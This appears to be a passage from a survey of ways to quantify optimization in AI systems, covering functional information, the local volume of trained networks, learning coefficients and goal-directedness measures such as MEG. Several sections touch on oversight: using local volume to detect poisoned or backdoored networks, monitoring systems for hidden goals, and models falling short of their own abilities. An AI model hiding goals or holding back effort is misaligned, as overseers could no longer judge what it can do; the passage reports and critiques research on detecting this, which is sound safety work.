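The paper's main example for AI compares OpenAI's GPT-5 with an expert human writer. Success means writing an excellent sentence, one with qualities such as originality or literary force. The calculation uses these inputs:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful English sentences of about 3 to 20 words | 5 × 10²¹ | Another researcher's estimate |
| Excellent sentences | 10⁷ | Assumed, from 2,000 great works with 5,000 sentences each |
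| Baseline distribution | All meaningful sentences equally likely | Assumed |
| Expert's chance of writing an excellent sentence | About 1 | Assumed |
| Entropy of human prose | 0.77 bits per character | Measured on 4,341 Project Gutenberg texts |
| Entropy of GPT-5 prose | 0.74 bits per character | Measured on 197 long samples |
| Length of a sentence | 100 characters | Assumed |
| Correction for other errors in the entropy step | 0 | Assumed |

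The steps are as follows.

1. Dividing 10⁷ by 5 × 10²¹ gives a baseline probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for an excellent sentence, or 48.8 bits.
2. The expert is assumed to succeed every time, so the expert's lift plus 1 is 1/(2 × 10⁻¹⁵) = 5 × 10¹⁴. This is also 48.8 bits.
3. Over 100 characters, the difference in entropy is 100 × (0.74 − 0.77) = −3 bits. The paper takes this to mean that GPT-5's chance of success is 2⁻³, or one eighth, of the expert's.
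4. One eighth of 5 × 10¹⁴ is 6.25 × 10¹³, so GPT-5 scores 45.8 bits.

Chattopadhyay measured only the two entropy rates for this calculation, and they don't show how good the writing is. Nobody rated GPT-5's sentences. Random typing has far more entropy than good prose, at 4.75 bits per character if 26 letters and a space are equally likely. By the formula in step 3, it would produce excellent sentences about 2³⁹⁸ times as often as the expert, which is impossible for a probability. A program that always printed the same excellent sentence would have zero entropy, so the formula would put its chance of success at 2⁻⁷⁷ times the expert's, even though it would succeed every time.

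The 3-bit difference is therefore not evidence that GPT-5 writes excellent sentences one eighth as often as an expert. It is also sensitive to small changes in the inputs, and would increase to 4 bits if the median entropy of the human texts, 0.78, were used instead of the mean. Chattopadhyay describes the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate, but step 3 has a more basic problem than imprecision.

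The expert's 48.8 bits follow from the definition of functional information, but they depend entirely on the assumed counts. The 10⁷ figure covers only sentences in existing great works. If there were 10¹² excellent sentences, most of them still unwritten, the functional information would be only 32 bits. Estimates based on known protein sequences can be too high for the same reason. The expert's success rate is also assumed, not observed, because the paper considers only an expert who is already "conditioned on producing exemplary sentence-scale text".

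Chattopadhyay suggests using the measure on tasks where unit tests or a proof checker can decide which answers are valid, which would remove most of these assumptions. Researchers could estimate P(V) by running the system and δ by running a baseline model, as long as the baseline sometimes succeeded. If it never did, they would need a rare-event method to estimate δ, and those methods have been checked only down to about 30 bits.

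## Trained neural networks: what fraction of weight settings would do as well

Functional information also applies to a neural network itself. A configuration is then one setting of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The lower the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, the higher the degree of function. Developers start training from randomly drawn weights, so the distribution they draw from is a natural baseline. The less likely randomly drawn weights are to do at least as well as the trained network without training, the higher the functional information.

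### Networks found by guessing

For very small tasks, researchers can estimate this probability by sampling. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang et al., 2023) drew random weights until a network classified every training example correctly. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) repeated the experiment with tasks such as telling handwritten 0s from 7s, using up to 32 training images. Someone who labeled 16 images by tossing a coin would get them all right once in 65,536 tries on average, which is 16 bits. Each extra image would add a bit, doubling the expected number of tries, so sampling soon becomes impractical.

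The probability of success stayed about the same when Peleg and Hein widened one network from 269 weights to 43,746, but it fell when they added layers. So more weights don't in themselves make a working network rarer, just as longer Avida programs weren't always less likely to copy themselves.

After fitting 16 images of 0s and 7s, the networks found by guessing averaged 82.8% accuracy on new images, while networks trained by gradient descent (the usual method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss) averaged 96.3%. Chiang et al. had found the two methods comparable, but Peleg and Hein traced this to unsuitable starting weights that made gradient descent stall early. When they continued training from networks found by guessing, average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%. The networks that gradient descent reaches are therefore unusual even among those that fit the training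 images, and working well on new images takes more bits of optimization than fitting the training images.

*Density of states in neural networks* (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024) goes beyond plain sampling for networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. Even 100 such weights have far too many settings to check one by one, so the researchers used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count a material's states at each energy. The algorithm moves through the settings by flipping a few weights at a time, while updating an estimate of how common each error level is. It always accepts a move to a rarer level but often rejects a move to a more common one. Once it visits all levels equally often, the estimates are accurate up to a constant factor. The counts must add up to the total number of settings, which fixes that factor and gives the functional information at every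 error level.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used the same algorithm on networks with 76,000 to 152,000 binary weights, and sorted the settings by accuracy on new images as well as on training images. These are their results for one network on the ten handwritten digits:

| Training images | Typical accuracy of random networks that fit them all | Accuracy after gradient descent |
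|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

The gap generally narrowed with more data in their other tests too. This helps explain why earlier studies, which used very different amounts of data, disagreed about whether random networks generalize well. To save computation, Pakman and colleagues counted only settings with at most five training errors, so their results show how common such settings are relative to each other but not the total number of bits. Some runs still took more than 600 hours.

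### Measuring the space around one network

Neither approach is practical for a language model with millions of weights. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) instead estimates a network's local volume, the probability that randomly drawn weights would be close to that network's weights and produce almost the same behavior.

1. Choose a trained network.
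2. Decide how similar another network's behavior must be. Scherlis and Belrose compare the two networks' output probabilities on data kept out of training, and usually allow an average KL divergence of up to 0.01 nats.
3. Pick a random direction in the space of weights, and find the distance r that one can move in that direction before the divergence exceeds the limit.
4. Repeat this for 100 or more directions. With N weights, the volume of the region is proportional to the average of rᴺ.
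5. Weight each part of the region by how likely the initial distribution is to produce it. This turns the volume into a probability. It also avoids infinite volumes, which arise when some weights have no effect on behavior.

The power N makes step 4 very difficult. For a network with a million weights, a direction that allows a move 1% farther contributes about 10⁴³²¹ times as much to the average. The largest term therefore almost entirely determines the average, and a sample of a few hundred random directions will almost certainly miss the directions that contribute most.

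Suppose the region is an ellipsoid with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the other half. Its volume equals that of a ball of radius 10, because volume depends on the product of the radii. But a random direction is a mixture of all the axes, so a line from the center typically leaves the region at a distance of about 1.4, mostly because of the short axes. A volume estimate based on that distance is therefore too small by a factor of about 7 for every weight. For a network with a million weights, this overstates the improbability by about 2.8 million bits.

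Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error with importance sampling, choosing flatter directions more often. They find these directions with little computation by using records that Adam, a popular training algorithm, already keeps about each weight. This produced clearly larger volume estimates. Larger estimates are almost always better, because the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10ᵐ is at most one in 10ᵐ. But Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how close the estimates are to the true values.

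They tested a network with 4,810 weights that reads handwritten digits, an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, and Pythia 31M, a small open language model with about 31 million weights. For Pythia, they estimated the probability at about one in 10 to the power of 360 million, which is 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 bits per weight.

The 1.2 billion bits measure improbability under the initial distribution, so they aren't a minimum size for the model's file. Computers usually store a weight in 32 bits or fewer, so a copy of the model takes up less space than that. The estimate can exceed the file size because the method probably underestimates the volume, and because training can move weights to values that the initial distribution rarely produces.

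### More training, more data and bad data

Pythia's local volume fell sharply early in training and then more steadily, so the number of bits kept rising. Scherlis and Belrose had predicted this because they expected a network that has learned more to take longer to describe.

They also compared two versions of the image classifier, one trained normally and one "poisoned" by also rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images. Both did well on the ordinary training images, but the poisoned network did worse on new ones. By the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller local volume, and so more bits. For much of training it had the larger volume, probably because the poisoning was slowing its learning. The order switched after about 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network began to overfit.

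The final difference also appeared when Scherlis and Belrose measured local volume using only the ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. They hope such measurements could eventually help reveal backdoors or other hidden behavior. But one pair of classifiers is little evidence for this, and an auditor would rarely have an otherwise identical clean network for comparison.

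A network that needs more bits doesn't always generalize worse. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, confirmed that poisoned networks usually have smaller volumes, even when the mislabeled examples amount to only about 3% of the original training data. But they also trained networks on additional, correctly labeled examples. These networks had smaller volumes, measured by loss on the original small dataset, than networks trained on that dataset alone, but were far more accurate on new images. A network may need extra bits because it has memorized wrong labels or because it has learned something useful, and its volume doesn't show which.

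### Other regions that do equally well

Local volume covers only one neighborhood of weight settings, so it gives too many bits if other regions do equally well. The figures for single RNA structures have the same problem.

Some of these regions are easy to identify. In a layer with 64 units, swapping two units along with all their connections leaves the network's behavior unchanged, so there are 64! (about 10⁸⁹) equivalent arrangements. If their neighborhoods don't overlap, counting them all lowers the figure by 296 bits. Scherlis and Belrose's method also excludes equivalent networks that can't be reached in a straight line without changing behavior along the way, and networks that are just as accurate but make different mistakes.

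A few hundred bits hardly matter next to a billion, but other regions of weight space that do as well might be vastly larger. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves that if a small network can do a task, a very large volume of bigger networks can do it too. Suppose a task needs only 10 units per layer and the network has 1,000. Each layer then has a million incoming weights, of which 10,000 lead to the 10 working units. Those 10,000 have to be roughly right, so that the working units compute the correct values and ignore the other units. The remaining 990,000 can take almost any values. If training produces a network that relies on all 1,000 units, the region around it could be a negligible part of the total volume of networks that do the task.

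Local volume is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the bits needed to do as well, and the limit may be very loose. In two tasks, gradient descent didn't find the largest regions that Fan and colleagues had measured. To explain this, they raise the same possibility, that many small regions with similar performance may together have been larger than the one big region.

### The learning coefficient

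Another approach is to measure how quickly the volume shrinks as the requirement gets stricter. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, shows that for small ε the volume of weight settings with a loss within ε of the minimum is roughly

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the learning coefficient. (The exact law can include another factor that changes much more slowly.) Taking minus the base-2 logarithm gives

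bits ≈ λ log₂(1/ε) − log₂ c

so halving the tolerated excess loss costs about λ bits. Researchers usually estimate the local learning coefficient, which describes the region around one trained network.

Networks with just two weights, u and v, show what determines λ.

| Excess loss | Settings within ε of the minimum | λ |
|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | A disc with radius √ε | 1 |
| (u + v)² | A strip with width proportional to √ε | 1/2 |
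| u⁴ | A strip with width proportional to ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

In the first row, both weights must be right, and each contributes 1/2 to λ. In the second, a change in u can cancel a change in v, so the data determine only their sum. In the third, v has no effect and the loss rises very slowly as u moves away from zero. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) explain in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that a model with d weights has λ = d/2 if the data determine all of them, and that every direction the data leave free lowers λ.

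The RNA results, put in the same form, have an exponent of about 3, because binding ten times more tightly made an aptamer about 1,000 times rarer (10 bits). For Pythia 31M, Scherlis and Belrose found an exponent of about half the number of weights, so halving the allowed KL divergence required roughly 15 million more bits. The RNA exponent is only a rough trend, but the contrast shows that rarity can grow with performance at very different rates.

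Pythia's exponent is also higher than the learning coefficients other researchers have found for neural networks, which are normally below d/2. Scherlis and Belrose suggest this is because they used KL divergence instead of training loss, or because of how they weighted the volume. Their sampling method may also raise the exponent. In the table's second row, for example, almost every random direction leaves the strip at a distance proportional to √ε. Squaring that distance to estimate the area gives an exponent of 1, but the true exponent is 1/2.

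The coefficient λ has a practical interpretation in data compression. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) consider a sender who first describes a model and then uses it to encode n data points. The number of bits needed to describe the model to within ε is −log₂ of the share of weight settings that are close enough, which is functional information with a uniform baseline. The best ε for n data points is proportional to 1/n, so the description takes about λ log₂ n bits. Each doubling of the data therefore justifies describing the model with about λ more bits.

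The connection was tested on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights by compressing each model until its loss rose by a set amount. Models with larger estimated coefficients generally tolerated less compression. When the models were compressed by storing their weights less precisely, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. This supports the estimates but can't show that they are exact, because nobody knows the true coefficient of a large language model.

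The coefficient is hard to estimate at this scale. The standard method moves the weights randomly around their trained values, favoring low loss, and measures how much the loss rises on average. Ji and colleagues found that the method's usual settings moved each weight in a billion-weight Pythia model by several times the weight's own size, which changed the model's predictions. Holding the weights closer to their trained values fixed this, but the estimate then reflected only how tightly they were held.

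They therefore limited the movements to a region where the predictions stayed the same, and studied how the model learned to match brackets. They tracked how sensitive the predictions were to changes in the weights of each of the model's 144 components, and compared this with the effect of removing the component's output. The two tended to change together during training, with a typical correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model, so it is only modest evidence that measuring sensitivity can show which components are learning a skill.

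The coefficient also can't replace the total number of bits, because two networks with the same λ can differ by millions of bits if their constants c differ. But it can reveal differences in complexity between models with similar training losses, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research.

### Starting from a pretrained model

All these figures would change if the baseline were a model already trained on large amounts of text. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes experiments that added random changes to the weights of Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. With 1,000 random changes per model, some versions did better than the original on tasks such as mathematics problems, and this was more common in larger models. If at least one random change in 1,000 gives a certain improvement, that improvement takes at most about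 10 bits relative to the pretrained model, while the improved model might take billions of bits relative to random initial weights.

The improvements may not depend on special weight settings near the original. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains, then did at least as well on most reasoning tasks by adding a random bias to the model's output scores instead of changing its weights. They attribute the gains to producing varied answers and then selecting or voting among them, which is closer to best-of-n sampling than to finding a better network.

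### Crediting the training process

In Yudkowsky's terms, the training process is the optimizer in these calculations, and the trained network is its outcome. The bits measure how much training had to specify, not what the network can bring about. Pythia 31M may have needed up to 1.2 billion bits, yet it is a very weak language model by current standards. A network that memorized millions of random labels would also need many bits but would be useless for anything else.

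The same trained network would also get a different score under another distribution of initial weights. To measure what a network can achieve, researchers have to look at its actions and their results.

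## A mouse in a grid and language model agents: measuring pursuit of a goal

Results alone can be misleading, because an agent that acts at random sometimes succeeds by luck and one that pursues a goal sometimes fails. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead proposed maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system will do.

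### How well a goal predicts a mouse

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and it moves left or right. Suppose it reaches the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation has five steps.

1. Write the goal as a utility function. Here, getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1.
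2. Find every average utility that some policy could achieve. (A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation.) Here the averages run from −1 to +1.
3. For each of these averages, find the most random policy that achieves it, meaning the one with the highest entropy. This assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does.
4. Among these policies, find the one that best predicts the mouse's actual moves, judged by the average logarithm of the probability it gives them.
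5. Subtract the score of a prediction that makes all actions equally likely.

The best prediction for this mouse is an 80% chance of moving toward the cheese. That prediction scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50 nats, while a prediction of 50% scores −0.69. The mouse's MEG is therefore 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits.

Optimization power scores the outcome instead. If the baseline is a random move, getting the cheese scores 1 bit and missing it scores 0, so this mouse averages 0.8 bits.

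| Mouse | Chance of getting the cheese | MEG | Expected optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads for the cheese | 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Usually heads for it | 80% | 0.28 bits | 0.8 bits |
| Moves at random | 50% | 0 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Usually avoids it | 20% | 0.28 bits | 0.2 bits |
| Always avoids it | 0% | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The random mouse has half a bit of optimization power by luck, but its MEG is zero. The mouse that always avoids the cheese has no optimization power by the cheese-lover's ranking, but its MEG is as high as possible because its moves depend on where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make MEG negative for any system that does worse than random, which would give this mouse −1 bit.

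MEG can also be read as a measure of evidence. Over 100 moves, the 80% mouse provides about 28 bits of evidence for the cheese hypothesis, so its record is typically about 200 million times more probable under that hypothesis than under random movement.

### The link to functional information

The policies in step 3 give each action a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). The rationality parameter β is zero for random behavior, large for nearly perfect behavior and negative for avoidance. For the 80% mouse, β is ln 2.

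The logarithm of such a probability is β times the action's expected utility, minus an amount that is the same for every action in that situation. The mouse's behavior therefore affects the accuracy of the prediction only through the average utility the mouse earns. For a known goal, MEG is the smallest KL divergence from random action among policies that earn the same average utility as the mouse. This is the "least change" idea again, with the KL divergence taken in the direction that matches functional information. If 4 of 64 buttons release food, an agent that always presses one of the four scores log₂(64/4) = 4 bits on both MEG and functional information.

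MEG for a known goal can be zero even when behavior is very regular. A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, so its MEG for cheese is zero, the same as for a mouse that moves at random. Its MEG for being on the left is 1 bit.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG, like Garrabrant's measure, doesn't change if someone rescales the utilities or adds a constant to them. This wouldn't hold if β were fixed at 1. Doubling the utilities would then change the prediction's score from −0.13 to −0.018 nats for a mouse that always gets the cheese.

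They also prove that MEG is never negative and can't exceed the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of available actions. For twenty moves with four options each, the maximum is 40 bits. An agent reaches the maximum if it follows the only optimal policy or the only worst one.

Finally, MEG is zero for any goal that the system can't affect. Every policy then has the same average utility, and the most random one chooses all actions equally often. The best prediction is therefore no better than the random one.

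### Searching for an unknown goal

Someone monitoring an AI system may not know which goal to test. For example, a content recommender might be trying to change its users' preferences in an unknown direction. MEG for an unknown goal is the highest MEG for any utility function in a chosen class, such as all those that depend on the users' preferences.

The class has to leave out the system's own actions. Otherwise, any system that never varies its behavior would get the maximum score, because preferences could be chosen afterward to fit what it did. MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's pursuit of goals about the text it writes would therefore reveal little.

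They also prove a result about goals far in the future. If a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its MEG for tomorrow is at least as high as its MEG for next week. This is because any utility function over next week's outcomes can be turned into one over tomorrow's states by giving each state the average utility it leads to. An observer can therefore look for evidence of long-term goals without waiting to see the long-term outcomes.

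### Optimal and careless agents near a cliff

The experiments used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. It gets +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. On 30% of moves, wind also pushes it one square up.

To calculate MEG, the researchers adjusted β until the predicted agent earned the same average reward as the real one. When the goal was unknown, they trained a small neural network to find the utility function that best predicted the agent. They tested optimal agents with goal regions of one to four squares, and agents that sometimes moved at random.

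| Agent | MEG for the actual reward (nats) | MEG for the best goal found (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Random 10% of the time | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Random 50% of the time | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Random 90% of the time | 0.008 | 0.09 |

A larger goal is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. The score for the actual reward mostly fell as the goal grew, although it rose slightly at four squares. The score for the best goal found stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal containing only those squares predicted its moves better. The search can also miss the best goal, which is why the best it found in the first row scored only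 34.3 nats, while the actual reward scored 37.8.

The fall from 37.8 to 2.4 nats is steep for an agent that still moves optimally nine times in ten. A likely reason is that random moves near a cliff lose a lot of reward. A much more random agent could get the same average reward by being careful only where mistakes lose the most, so the average reward gives little information about how the agent moves elsewhere.

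MEG would be hard to calculate for a modern AI agent. Recordings of the agent's behavior aren't enough, because the method requires trying out other policies in the same environment. Finding the right policies may also be infeasible in environments much larger than a small grid. And the score applies only to the situations tested. Two almost identical agents can get very different scores if different first moves lead them to spend their time in different places. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how well anyone can predict an agent's behavior in a new environment from its past behavior alone, assuming that an internal model of the world guides the agent.

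### Goals drawn at random

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid naming a goal at all. They imagine producing an agent's policy in two ways. One is to choose a policy at random. The other is to choose a reward function at random and then find a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for that reward. Their measure is

G = P(policy | random reward) / P(policy | random policy)

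With 10 states and four actions in each, there are about a million policies that always take the same action in a given state. If one random reward in 1,000 leads to a particular policy, that policy is about 1,000 times more likely to come from the second method than from the first, a ratio of about 10 bits.

Nobody can list every reward function, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on examples of both kinds of policy. If the classifier gives a 90% chance that a policy came from a reward, G is 0.9/0.1 = 9. In tests on 10,000 small random environments, the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies made for a reward stayed less often and tended to move to states with more options for where to go next.

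They also tried a related idea on LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model from Meta. To imitate frequent rewards, they trained some copies on every token of solutions to mathematics problems. To imitate rare rewards, they trained others on only one or ten random tokens per solution. A classifier using the models' internal activity could tell these copies apart, even on a different set of problems. This is evidence that training leaves detectable traces, but it doesn't show that the copies trained on fewer tokens pursued goals more than the others did.

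### Whether language models use the abilities they have

Poor results can come from a lack of ability or a lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, argue that MEG and similar measures fail to separate the two. They instead compare a model's performance with what its own abilities should allow:

GD = (actual average − random average) / (average with full use of abilities − random average)

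GD is 1 for a model that uses its abilities fully, however limited they are, and 0 for one that does no better than chance. A value above 1 means the researchers have misjudged the model's abilities.

Two mice that each reach the cheese 80% of the time have the same expected optimization power, 0.8 bits, but can differ in GD. The first mouse always follows its nose, which points the right way only 80% of the time, so its GD is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1. The second has a perfect nose but follows it only 80% of the time, so its GD is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The second mouse has a lower GD because it could reach the cheese more often by always following its nose, while the first already does as well as its nose allows.

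MEG can separate these mice too, if the analyst predicts their moves from what they smell instead of from where the cheese is. The first mouse then scores 1 bit and the second still scores 0.28. So the criticism is fair whenever the analyst's description leaves out an agent's limitations. A description of a language model usually has to leave them out, because nobody knows exactly what the model can perceive and work out.

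Everitt and colleagues estimated the models' abilities by testing each part of a task separately. The tasks involved three to five imaginary blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters high. The models could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%.

- Information gathering: build the tallest possible tower from two blocks.
- Cognitive effort: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
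- Plan and execute: do the same, but also build the towers, with a 20% chance that each action goes wrong and a 20% chance of an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
- Combined: do all of this without being told the heights.

For the first task, they asked each model only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. A simulation then added errors of that size to the real heights and chose the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. Two random blocks have a combined height of 15 centimeters on average. If the simulation's towers averaged 17 centimeters and the model's own towers averaged 16, the model's GD would be 0.5.

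The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all now several generations old. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though even they seemed to fall slightly short on the information gathering and combined tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but continued without doing so.

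The GD scores differed from plain performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high GD on it because they built towers as well during the full task as when building was the whole task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when tested on building alone but did no better than other models on the full task, so their GD was lower.

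The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something general about a model. Instructions made a limited difference. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed far below what its measuring skill allowed.

The method assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. A model that is careless in both will seem less able than it is, so its goal-directedness (GD) score will be too high. The score also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Developers often train models to keep answers short, and a model that measures a block only once may be consistently pursuing brevity.

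### The case against an objective measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. Several of their examples are variations on the mouse in a grid.

In the first case, the grid contains no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good at getting cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for it. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed toward whatever it can't influence. This objection works against the informal wording, since the hypothesis that the mouse is optimizing for cheese does predict random wandering, but not against the formula, which gives every mouse in that grid an MEG of zero by the theorem on goals a system can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest score available there, so all behaviors are equally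 goal-directed. That is correct, but the behaviors are equal because none of them provides any evidence of a goal.

Their second example replaces the mouse with a stone that craves cheese but can't move. They accept that the theorem may cover this case. The stone has only one available action, so its maximum MEG is log 1 = 0.

In the third example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the answer depends on whether the mouse's choice counts as affecting the outcome. But MEG is zero either way, as long as both moves have the same utility. Everitt and colleagues' formula handles these examples less well than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest, because GD is 0 divided by 0 if random behavior does as well as the best the agent could manage.

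The examples show that MEG can't detect a goal that an agent has no way to pursue. In an empty grid, a mouse that wants cheese scores zero, the same as one that doesn't. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence that an AI system has no goal, because the test may have given it no opportunity to act on one.

Their objection about precision is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar may want that piece, any cheese, or just something yellow. If the grid contains only one piece of cheddar, all these goals predict the same moves and have the same MEG. Researchers can separate some of them by changing the grid, for instance by adding a lemon, but they can't test every distinction.

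MEG is also harder to apply when agents interact. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that can each see what the other decides. Each decision then influences the other, but MEG requires a causal model without loops. If each mouse sees only the other's previous move, the loop disappears, and an analyst can treat the second mouse as part of the environment. But the score then holds only as long as the second mouse doesn't change how it behaves, which is a serious restriction for AI systems that deal with people or with each other.

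Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence, since many different weight settings can produce the same behavior, and a network's activity while it runs may be easier to interpret than its weights.

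They conclude that these scores describe the fit between a system and the observer's way of modeling it. MacDermott and colleagues largely accept this, since they began from Dennett's view and warn that the choice of variables strongly affects MEG. Functional information depends on the observer's choices in the same way.

### Tests of newer agents

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both a model's behavior and its internal representations in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, find its way through text mazes one step at a time, and compared each step with the best possible ones. It chose a best step 97.3% of the time in 7 by 7 mazes and 78.7% of the time in 15 by 15 mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference.

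However, a useless key easily distracted the model. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken steps went toward the key. The researchers suggest that the model learned from its training data that keys matter in games.

To find out whether other mistakes came from a faulty picture of the maze, the researchers trained a classifier to reconstruct the model's internal map from its activity. Judging the model's steps by this map is like judging the mouse with the poor nose by what it smells. On average, 57.9% of the steps that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. Some of those matches must be coincidence, because only four steps are possible and often more than one is right. The model's steps also fitted the real maze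 better overall than the reconstructed one, and simple changes to its activity didn't reliably change its behavior. Faulty maps are a plausible but unproven cause of many of the mistakes.

When most of the maze was hidden until the model came near, GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps and walked into walls. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking also retraced its steps and headed for known dead ends. The researchers left such mazes out of their main tests because they couldn't tell a lack of ability from a lack of persistence.

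Agents can also lose track of a goal during a long task. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists MEG among the formal measures of consistency, and reports that distractions and accumulated errors still pull agents away from their goals. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether such failures look like steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like confusion. They ran models at least 30 times on most questions and divided the error into two parts:

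error = bias² + variance

Bias comes from making the same mistake every time, and variance from making different ones. The researchers' measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that is variance. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. This share grew as the models reasoned or acted for longer. On coding tasks, this held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same task, which had similar scores. Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions, but tended to fail less consistently on the hardest.

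Hägele and colleagues expect failures of future AI to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their measure only partly supports this, because it describes a system's remaining errors, not how strongly the system pursues any goal. With squared error, which they used for coding, error-incoherence is 0% for the mouse that always avoids the cheese, 50% for the random mouse, and 80% for the mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time. The last mouse gets the cheese most often, but it has the highest error-incoherence because its few failures follow no pattern.

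Varied answers also don't always mean that a model is confused. Hägele and colleagues measured how much the answers to open-ended safety questions varied in wording and content, but an agent with a fixed goal might give many different answers that all serve it. Their coding results avoid this problem because they depend only on which tests the finished program passes.

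## Code breaking, biology experiments and unintended actions: do the measures track danger?

Goal-directedness is different from danger. A thermostat pursues its goal consistently and harms nobody, while an erratic AI agent with access to a power grid could do great damage. Optimization power, functional information and local volume also differ from danger, since none of them is defined in terms of harm. These measures could still be useful warnings if systems with high scores tended to be more dangerous.

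### What a test would have to compare

A measure tracks danger if ranking AI systems by their bits gives roughly the same order as ranking them by the harm they could do. Testing this requires a score for each system and a separate estimate of the harm it could do. Ten systems, for example, make 45 pairs. A good measure would rank the more dangerous system higher in most of them, while a measure unrelated to danger would do so in about half.

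Yudkowsky proposed optimization power partly to discuss dangerous AI, but the essays that define it contain no comparison between a system's optimization power and how dangerous the system is. The papers by MacDermott and colleagues on MEG, Scherlis and Belrose on local volume, and Chattopadhyay on rare-valid lift contain no such comparison for their measures either.

The comparison would be hard to do well because nobody can safely observe the most harm a system could do. Researchers would need a substitute, such as success on dangerous tasks in a closed test environment. A good result could also be misleading. New models tend to beat old ones at nearly everything, so any number that grows from one generation to the next, even training cost, would rank most pairs of models correctly. The most informative pairs would have similar abilities but different potential for harm, such as the same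 model with and without internet access.

### 439 bits and no victims

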